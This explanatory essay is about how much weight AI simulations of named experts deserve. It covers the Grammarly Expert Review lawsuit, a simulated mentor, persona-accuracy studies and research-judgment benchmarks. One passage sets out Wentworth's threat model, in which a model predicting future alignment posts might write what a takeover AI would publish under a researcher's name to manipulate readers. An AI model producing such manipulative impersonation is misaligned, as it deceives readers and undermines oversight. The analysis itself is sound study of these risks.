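In August 2025, the writing software company Grammarly began selling feedback under the names of real people. According to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), customers who paid $12 a month could submit a text to a tool called Expert Review, which displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece". Short comments then appeared beside the text, each with an expert's name. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by that person, and a button for inserting an example. The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and hundreds of journalists, academics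 and other writers. Grammarly had not asked the experts, some of whom were dead, for permission.

The technology journalist Casey Newton discovered in March 2026 that he was one of the experts whose names Grammarly's AI tool used, and wrote about it in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. Grammarly offered to let people opt out, then announced on 11 March that it was withdrawing the tool. Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who thought the tool misrepresented their voices, Times Higher Education reported in *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). He apologised and said that very few people had used it. *Grammarly Sued Over AI Feature That Used Real Experts’ Names Without Consent* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he still wants a version in which experts have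 more control over how the company represents them.

Later the same day, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Superhuman in a federal court in New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool had used without consent. She argues that this broke New York and California laws against using people's names commercially without their permission. Mehrotra says the claims have no merit. The case, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.*, went to Judge John G. Koeltl. As of June 2026, Law360's page on the case listed no coverage after the filing, and no ruling or settlement seems to have been reported.

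The people involved thought the advice was poor. Newton called the comments under the name of Kara Swisher, another technology journalist, "bad advice that is not from Kara Swisher". He also received comments from a simulated John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. In a passage quoted by FlowingData's *Grammarly pretends to provide expert reviews* (2026), Newton said he would have paid good money for the real Carreyrou's advice, but the simulation offered "only the most anodyne of advice". The comments under Angwin's name included "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake".

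Any competent editor might say those things to almost anyone, and nothing in them depends on Angwin's 25 years of reporting on privacy and technology. "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront" is closer to her field but still generic. Expert Review is therefore a counterexample to the hope that a real name will make a model's criticism less bland, though it may be a weak one. Newton and Angwin had good reason to be annoyed and to pick unflattering examples, and a short margin comment leaves little room for originality. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the tool with and without the names.

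### Judgments nobody made

Angwin objects that the advice was not hers, regardless of its quality. She even describes the feedback as helpful at one point in her complaint. In a New York Times article quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she called the tool "a deepfake of my mind". According to her complaint, a user who followed the advice and got a bad grade, or a poor evaluation at work, might blame her, although she had never seen the text and might disagree with the advice entirely. She could not explain the advice or take it back, as a real editor could, because she did not know it existed.

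Misattribution can also harm the user. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback "feel more credible", and dismissed as "garbage" the defence that the suggestions were only "inspired by" the experts. Kaag has an interest, since he recorded 30 hours of commentary for a company that sells conversations based on scholars' own words. Unearned credibility does little damage if the comment is "Sharpen the opening". But suppose a simulated Carreyrou told a young reporter that her evidence against a company was strong enough to publish. She might go ahead because she trusted his experience with Theranos, when nobody with that experience had looked at it.

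A lack of criticism can mislead in the same way. An author might tell colleagues that a simulated version of a famous critic found no serious problem, and after two or three retellings, people may think the real critic approved. The simulated opinion could also end up in the training data or documents used for later simulations of the same person. Gwern proposed marking simulated commenters with a prefix in their usernames so that nobody, "including future LLMs", would confuse them with real ones. An author who wanted to keep a comment would have to copy or quote it and take full responsibility for any mistakes in it.

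### A simulated mentor

Even a carefully built simulation can make confident errors. Karen Watkins, who studies how adults learn at work, chairs the board of the foundation that Reda Sadki runs and has coached him since 2016. In August 2026, Sadki spent three hours building a simulation of her that could search the foundation's records and his messages. In *Be careful, Karen*, he reports that it was warm, recognisable and useful. But it also described a document as waiting for her signature, when she had signed it four weeks earlier, and expressed regret over a six-month silence between them, when he and Watkins had already spoken that day.

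Sadki traced four false statements to a folder of meeting records that the simulation had not opened, and the mistake about the signature to an out-of-date list. The errors came from missing or outdated information rather than poor imitation of Watkins, who would have known the facts and might have said much the same if given the wrong ones. But the simulation made them in the tone she uses when carrying out a formal duty, which made them easier to believe. A simulated critic needs accurate information about the user's situation as well as about the expert, and fidelity tests usually supply the information about the situation in advance.

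The simulation then criticised how Sadki dealt with the foundation's partners, saying that he led with a gift and never named the price. He replied that it had misread every relationship. In one, for example, his contact controlled no budget, so pressing for money would have ended the relationship and gained nothing. The simulation had guessed his strategy from a list of which agreements had been signed. Sadki is not a neutral judge of criticism of himself, and the simulation may have been right about one or two of the partners. Either way, his proposed remedy works, which is for a simulation to ask about an apparent pattern instead of announcing a verdict.

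He also ran the simulation on ten test questions and scored the answers on a checklist of how Watkins works. At first it failed to hold him to any of his commitments. The records were again the cause, because he had marked every commitment as unverified and had forbidden the simulation to state unverified claims as facts. After he checked the list, its accountability score on that question rose from 0.53 to 0.67. This is one person's experiment with his own scoring, but it shows that a weak critic may lack evidence rather than judgment, and that it can be hard to tell which from its answers.

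One of the ten questions was about misattribution. Sadki asked the simulation to write to the rest of the board as Watkins, saying that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. He explained that she was travelling and would approve anyway. The simulation refused because the board would be reading an approval she had not given, and it offered to help him write to them under his own name.

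## How much weight does a simulated expert's verdict deserve?

If the simulated Watkins had written to the board as Sadki asked, the other members would have had only her name to assess. A bare approval contains no argument, so its weight depends entirely on who gives it. A simulation's approval deserves only as much weight as its record of predicting what Watkins would approve justifies.

Unlike a verdict, an objection can sometimes be checked without relying on the expert's authority. If a simulated statistician warns that a trial with 40 patients is too small to detect a five-point improvement, anyone who knows the formula can check this. The simulated justices' questions could similarly help a lawyer even if no real justice would have asked them, whereas Grammarly was using the experts' names to sell its product.

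If readers can check a simulated expert's objection themselves, it doesn't matter how faithfully the model reproduces the expert's reasoning. A verdict relies on the expert's authority, so it deserves weight only if someone has measured that fidelity. This distinction seems right, but many objections fall between these two cases.

### Objections that are hard to check

Some objections are too expensive to check routinely. If a simulated biologist says that a drug's effect will disappear in older mice, testing this might take a year and $50,000. If the check could avoid wasting $1 million on a trial, it is worth paying for when the objection has more than a 5% chance of being right. The user can estimate that chance from how often the simulation's earlier objections were right, whether or not it reasons like the real biologist. But most of those earlier objections will have been cheap to check,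 and the expensive ones may be right less often.

Other objections are too vague to check. "This isn't the important part of the problem" might be worth a week's thought if it came from a real expert with a good record, because she may have noticed something she can't yet put into words. There may be nothing similar behind a simulation's remark. The user can ask the simulation what they should expect to see if the objection is right. They can check a specific answer, but if the simulation can't give one, the objection is just a verdict.

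The weight a verdict deserves also depends on the reader's competence. Someone puzzled by an expert's objection has reason to suspect they have missed something, so the source of an argument can be evidence even after they have read it. A reader who cannot follow the objection at all must rely on the expert's authority. Removing the expert's name before assessing a simulated objection helps, because the reader may otherwise give a famous critic's weak point too much credit.

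Checking also covers only the objections that the simulation raised. A conclusion of "I see no serious problem" is always a verdict that the user must take on trust, however carefully they have checked everything else.

### What an objection or a silence is worth

Take the biologist whom the foundation wanted to simulate. Suppose she would object to 30% of proposals, and testing shows that the simulation objects to 80% of those and to 50% of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, it objects to 24 of the 30 that she would object to, and to 35 of the other 70. When it objects, the chance that she would object too is therefore

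24 / (24 + 35) ≈ 41%.

When it has no objection, the chance that she would have one is

6 / (6 + 35) ≈ 15%.

The simulation's objection is weak evidence that the expert herself would object, because the simulation objects to more than half of what it reviews. The absence of an objection is more informative, since it halves the chance that she would object.

The simulation agrees with the expert on only 59 of the 100 proposals, while always predicting that she has no objection would match her on 70. The simulation can still save her time. If she read only the proposals it objected to, she would read 59 and skip 41, including six she would have objected to. Whether the time saved justifies missing those six depends on how much harm a missed objection would do.

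These figures concern what she would say, but applicants usually care more about whether their project will fail. Suppose 70% of the projects she objects to would fail, compared with 40% of the others, which makes 49% overall. An objection from her raises the chance of failure from 49% to 70%. One from the simulation raises it only to 52%, because she probably wouldn't have objected. (This assumes that the simulated objection has no merit of its own, which the applicant can judge by reading it.)

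Several objections ought to count for more than one. The odds that she would object start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and each simulated objection multiplies them by 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. Five objections give

0.43 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 4.5,

which is a probability of about 82%. But this multiplication requires the simulations to be independent, meaning that once we know what she thinks, one simulation's answer tells us nothing about another's.

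Five runs of one model are far from independent. If they gave identical answers on 90% of proposals and independent answers on the other 10%, five objections would raise the probability only to 42%, barely more than a single objection does. Objections from five different models would probably raise it more, but those models were trained on much of the same text and are likely to share some errors. The foundation can measure the effect of shared errors by running all five models on its test cases and counting how often they all object to proposals the expert objected to, and how often they all object to proposals she didn't.

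Reruns also let people fool themselves. Suppose an applicant runs the simulation five times and reports no objection if even one run produces none. If the runs are independent, 67% of the proposals the expert would object to would pass this way. The chance that she would object to a proposal that passes is then 23%, compared with 15% for a single run. Rewording a proposal until the simulation produces no objection probably has a similar effect.

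### Does an expert role make a model more accurate?

A simulated verdict might still deserve weight if playing an expert made the model better at the subject, but the evidence for this is poor. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave six language models prompts describing an expert, such as a mathematician. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest.

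On open-ended tasks, the expert roles raised scores for writing, role-play, science and extracting information, but lowered them for coding and, slightly, for maths and the humanities. In one example, a small model correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. When the prompt told it to act as a maths expert, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, although there is only one. Hu and colleagues think the roles help with tone, format and following instructions, but interfere with recalling facts.

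Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) were more positive in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions in subjects such as law, physics and algebra. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, an expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets. These figures are high partly because a loss of three or four points on a small set of questions could be statistically insignificant, and so count as no difference. Llama 3.1 70B benefited more than most models, but even with its best kind of role it improved on only 37% of the sets.

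Irrelevant details did more damage. Telling a model its name was Alexander or its favourite colour was green sometimes lowered its accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 percentage points. Those names did not refer to any particular expert, so if adding an expert's name changes a model's answers, that doesn't show that the model is using information about the expert.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and neither simulated a named person. Newer models may be less sensitive to such prompts. But the finding about tone suggests that a role can make a verdict sound more expert without making it more accurate, and can even make it less accurate.

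### Panels built from one model

Real panels help partly because their members make different mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs. The discussion transcripts showed why they had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

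A panel of simulated experts built from one model can reproduce only some of these disagreements. If one member doesn't know about a paper, the others probably don't either, unless one of them was given documents that include it. The members also start with the same expectations about which techniques work. A role prompt can most easily change how each member weighs the considerations, and differences in weighing accounted for about a fifth of the disagreements between the real researchers.

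Hu and colleagues cite work reporting that roles make panel members behave differently, but members who behave differently may still reach the same judgments. The simulated people in the study by Peng and colleagues were too much alike, and Helm and Dassori's simulated central bankers were hard to tell apart until they could retrieve the real bankers' past statements. A panel based on short profiles may therefore provide little more than one opinion, repeated by several members, though access to documents seems to help.

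A user can test whether a panel of simulated experts reproduces real disagreement by asking it questions on which the experts have publicly taken different sides. If two economists have disagreed for years about minimum wages, their simulations should disagree about them too, and for the same reasons. The user should then ask a question on which the experts are known to agree, because a model instructed to hold a lively debate may invent a dispute. The user can also compare the panel with the same number of runs that name no expert. If those runs raise the same objections, the panel's unanimity means only that the model gave its default answer several times.

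### What does winning a debate show?

Suppose a user has a model simulate a debate between Keynes and Hayek over a government spending plan, and a model judge picks Hayek as the winner. Hayek's case against the plan may be better, or the model that wrote both sides may have been trained on clearer summaries of Hayek or write his kind of argument more fluently. In a debate between two people, the more skilful speaker can win with the weaker case. Similarly, a model may argue one position much more skilfully than the other.

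The simulated Keynes might also have conceded too easily. Some of the simulated pupils tested by Do and colleagues usually changed their answer when told only that it was wrong. The historical characters tested by Sturgeon and colleagues were much quicker to abandon beliefs now known to be false than ones still accepted. If the model's own knowledge counts against a position, that position starts at a disadvantage, and the debate may just end in the view the model would have given anyway.

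The order of the speakers could also decide a close debate, because the judge may be biased by it. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two research proposals, models' probabilities for which was better changed by up to 25 percentage points.

Repeating the debate with changes can separate some of these explanations:

- Reverse the order of the speeches. If the first speaker wins both times, the result is about order.
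- Have the model argue both positions without names. If the case against the plan still wins, Hayek's name added nothing.
- Have each simulation argue the other's position. If the simulated Hayek wins when defending the plan, the model is probably better at writing Hayek than Keynes.

If the same position wins every debate, it may be the stronger one, or the model and the judge may share a bias towards it. More debates between copies of the same model won't settle which, but checking the factual claims in the transcripts might. For example, if the simulated Hayek argued that stimulus money would arrive after the recession had ended, the user can look up how quickly earlier programmes spent their money.

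### Would simulated alignment researchers do no worse than the originals?

The most ambitious use of simulated experts is to have them do the experts' work. John Wentworth, who studies AI alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), discussed on the Alignment Forum the idea of simulating many alignment researchers and having them solve alignment. The argument for it is that "it's not going to do any worse than the researchers would have done", and it might do better because a simulation can run faster than real time. Wentworth called it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and then explained why he wouldn't rely on it.

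His first objection is that predicting is different from simulating. An ideal simulation would copy the researchers' minds and let them work for years in a calm, safe environment. In practice, people propose asking a model trained on text to write, say, a Wentworth post from 2050. The model would predict what such a post would contain in the future it expects.

To be useful, the post has to contain something that nobody has worked out yet, so the model must go well beyond the writing it learned from. Wentworth joked that he might spend the decades repeating himself, which would make the prediction easy but pointless. But a model that predicts the future too well might predict that an AI will have taken over by 2050, and then write what that AI would publish under Wentworth's name, presumably to manipulate readers. Nobody knows how much room there is between too little generalisation and too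 much. Posts from the near future should be safer to request, but they will contain less that is new.

Wentworth thought that imitating researchers could help only if we were already fairly close to solving alignment, even if the prompt asks for a post from a world where no takeover happens. He argued that a prompt only selects among the futures the model already considers possible. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving, selecting a future where it does takes what he described as five bits of optimisation, since 1/32 is 1/2⁵. At 20 bits, or about one in a million, the most likely futures without a takeover might be ones where an asteroid or a nuclear war came first and nobody is doing alignment research.

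Commenters suggested ways around parts of this. One was to simulate a researcher living through the same day repeatedly, each time with written notes from the previous rounds but no memory of them. The model would never have to predict the distant future, and the real researcher could occasionally check whether its predictions were still on track. Another commenter pointed out that an unlikely world isn't necessarily a strange one. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is very improbable, but nothing in it would be unfamiliar to the model.

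Asking a current model to criticise today's draft as Wentworth mostly avoids the worry about a future AI, because the request isn't for a document from 2050, but the worry about generalisation still applies. A simulation is "no worse than the originals" only if it matches the researchers on problems they have not solved yet, and in the study by Gu and colleagues, a researcher's earlier papers helped models little with a new topic. A simulation that reproduces only the researchers' known ideas would do worse than they would, and it might also do harm if people stopped looking because they thought the experts had already considered the problem.

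Wentworth did not reject the idea entirely. If human-level AI were arriving next month and nobody could delay it, he would ask a model for alignment research from the future. He would start with the near future and read the results before going further ahead.

### Judging research without imitating anyone

Models might not need to imitate researchers if they could judge research well themselves. TASTE was designed mainly to measure how well they can. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences agreed 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After they discussed the proposals, the preferences they reported strong confidence in matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

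Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

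This doesn't establish that models have poor judgment. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final scores, while the models had not. One of the test's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is hardly enough for a considered opinion. With 92 pairs, each model's score also has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The "right" answers are themselves opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

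Part of the gap arose because the models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

The test also came close to simulating the researchers, because Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences. This helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. Even though these were recent models with real judgments to learn from, their explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A simulated researcher who approves of every proposal that uses a favourite technique would be a caricature.

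Models do much better when experiments can settle who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental judgment by giving models and human experts eight AI research problems. The model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts and needed an estimated 2.3 times less computing power to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. At Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in models. For deception, their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. These agents made progress by trying things and measuring the results, which didn't require them to sound or think like any particular person.

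Matching what researchers will choose to do is harder. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches.

A simulated researcher's verdict that a project is unpromising therefore has little to support it. The simulation may not predict the researcher's opinion, and the model's own opinion is not much better than chance, at least on TASTE's proposals. An explanation of which experiment would fail and why is more useful, because models can be very good at producing one and the user can run the experiment to check it.

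### Critic, debater, red-teamer, stand-in

An author should consider a simulated expert's objections but not defer to them. They should judge each one as if it came from an anonymous reader, fix what turns out to be wrong, and ask for specifics where an objection is vague. The simulation's praise should count for almost nothing unless someone has tested how often it praises work the expert would reject. The author should also not tell anyone that the expert has reviewed the draft.

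The arguments in a simulated debate can help readers find the points on which two positions depend, especially if they have read only one side. The result is usually not useful. If the same side keeps winning after the user has changed the order, the names and the judge, that is modest evidence about the position, but hardly any evidence about which expert would have won.

Red-teaming is the best use for a panel. Correlated errors matter less when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible, because an extra objection takes only the time needed to check it and a duplicate does little harm. They matter a great deal when the panel finds nothing, because five reports from one model can all miss the same flaw. Before relying on a clean report, the user should plant known flaws of the most damaging kinds in the plan and see how many the panel catches. If it misses four out of ten, a clean report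 on the real plan is weak reassurance.

A stand-in for an absent expert needs the most fidelity, because its users want the verdict itself. They should first test it on held-out cases like the one at hand, and should report its answer as a forecast, such as "there is a 41% chance that she would object". That may be good enough for deciding which proposals she should read first, or for a choice she can reverse when she returns, but it shouldn't count as her vote or consent. Someone can usually ask her if she is only travelling. If she has died, users can test the model on her last writings, provided it hasn't seen them. But a question that arose after her death has no answer to compare with, so the forecast should be less confident.
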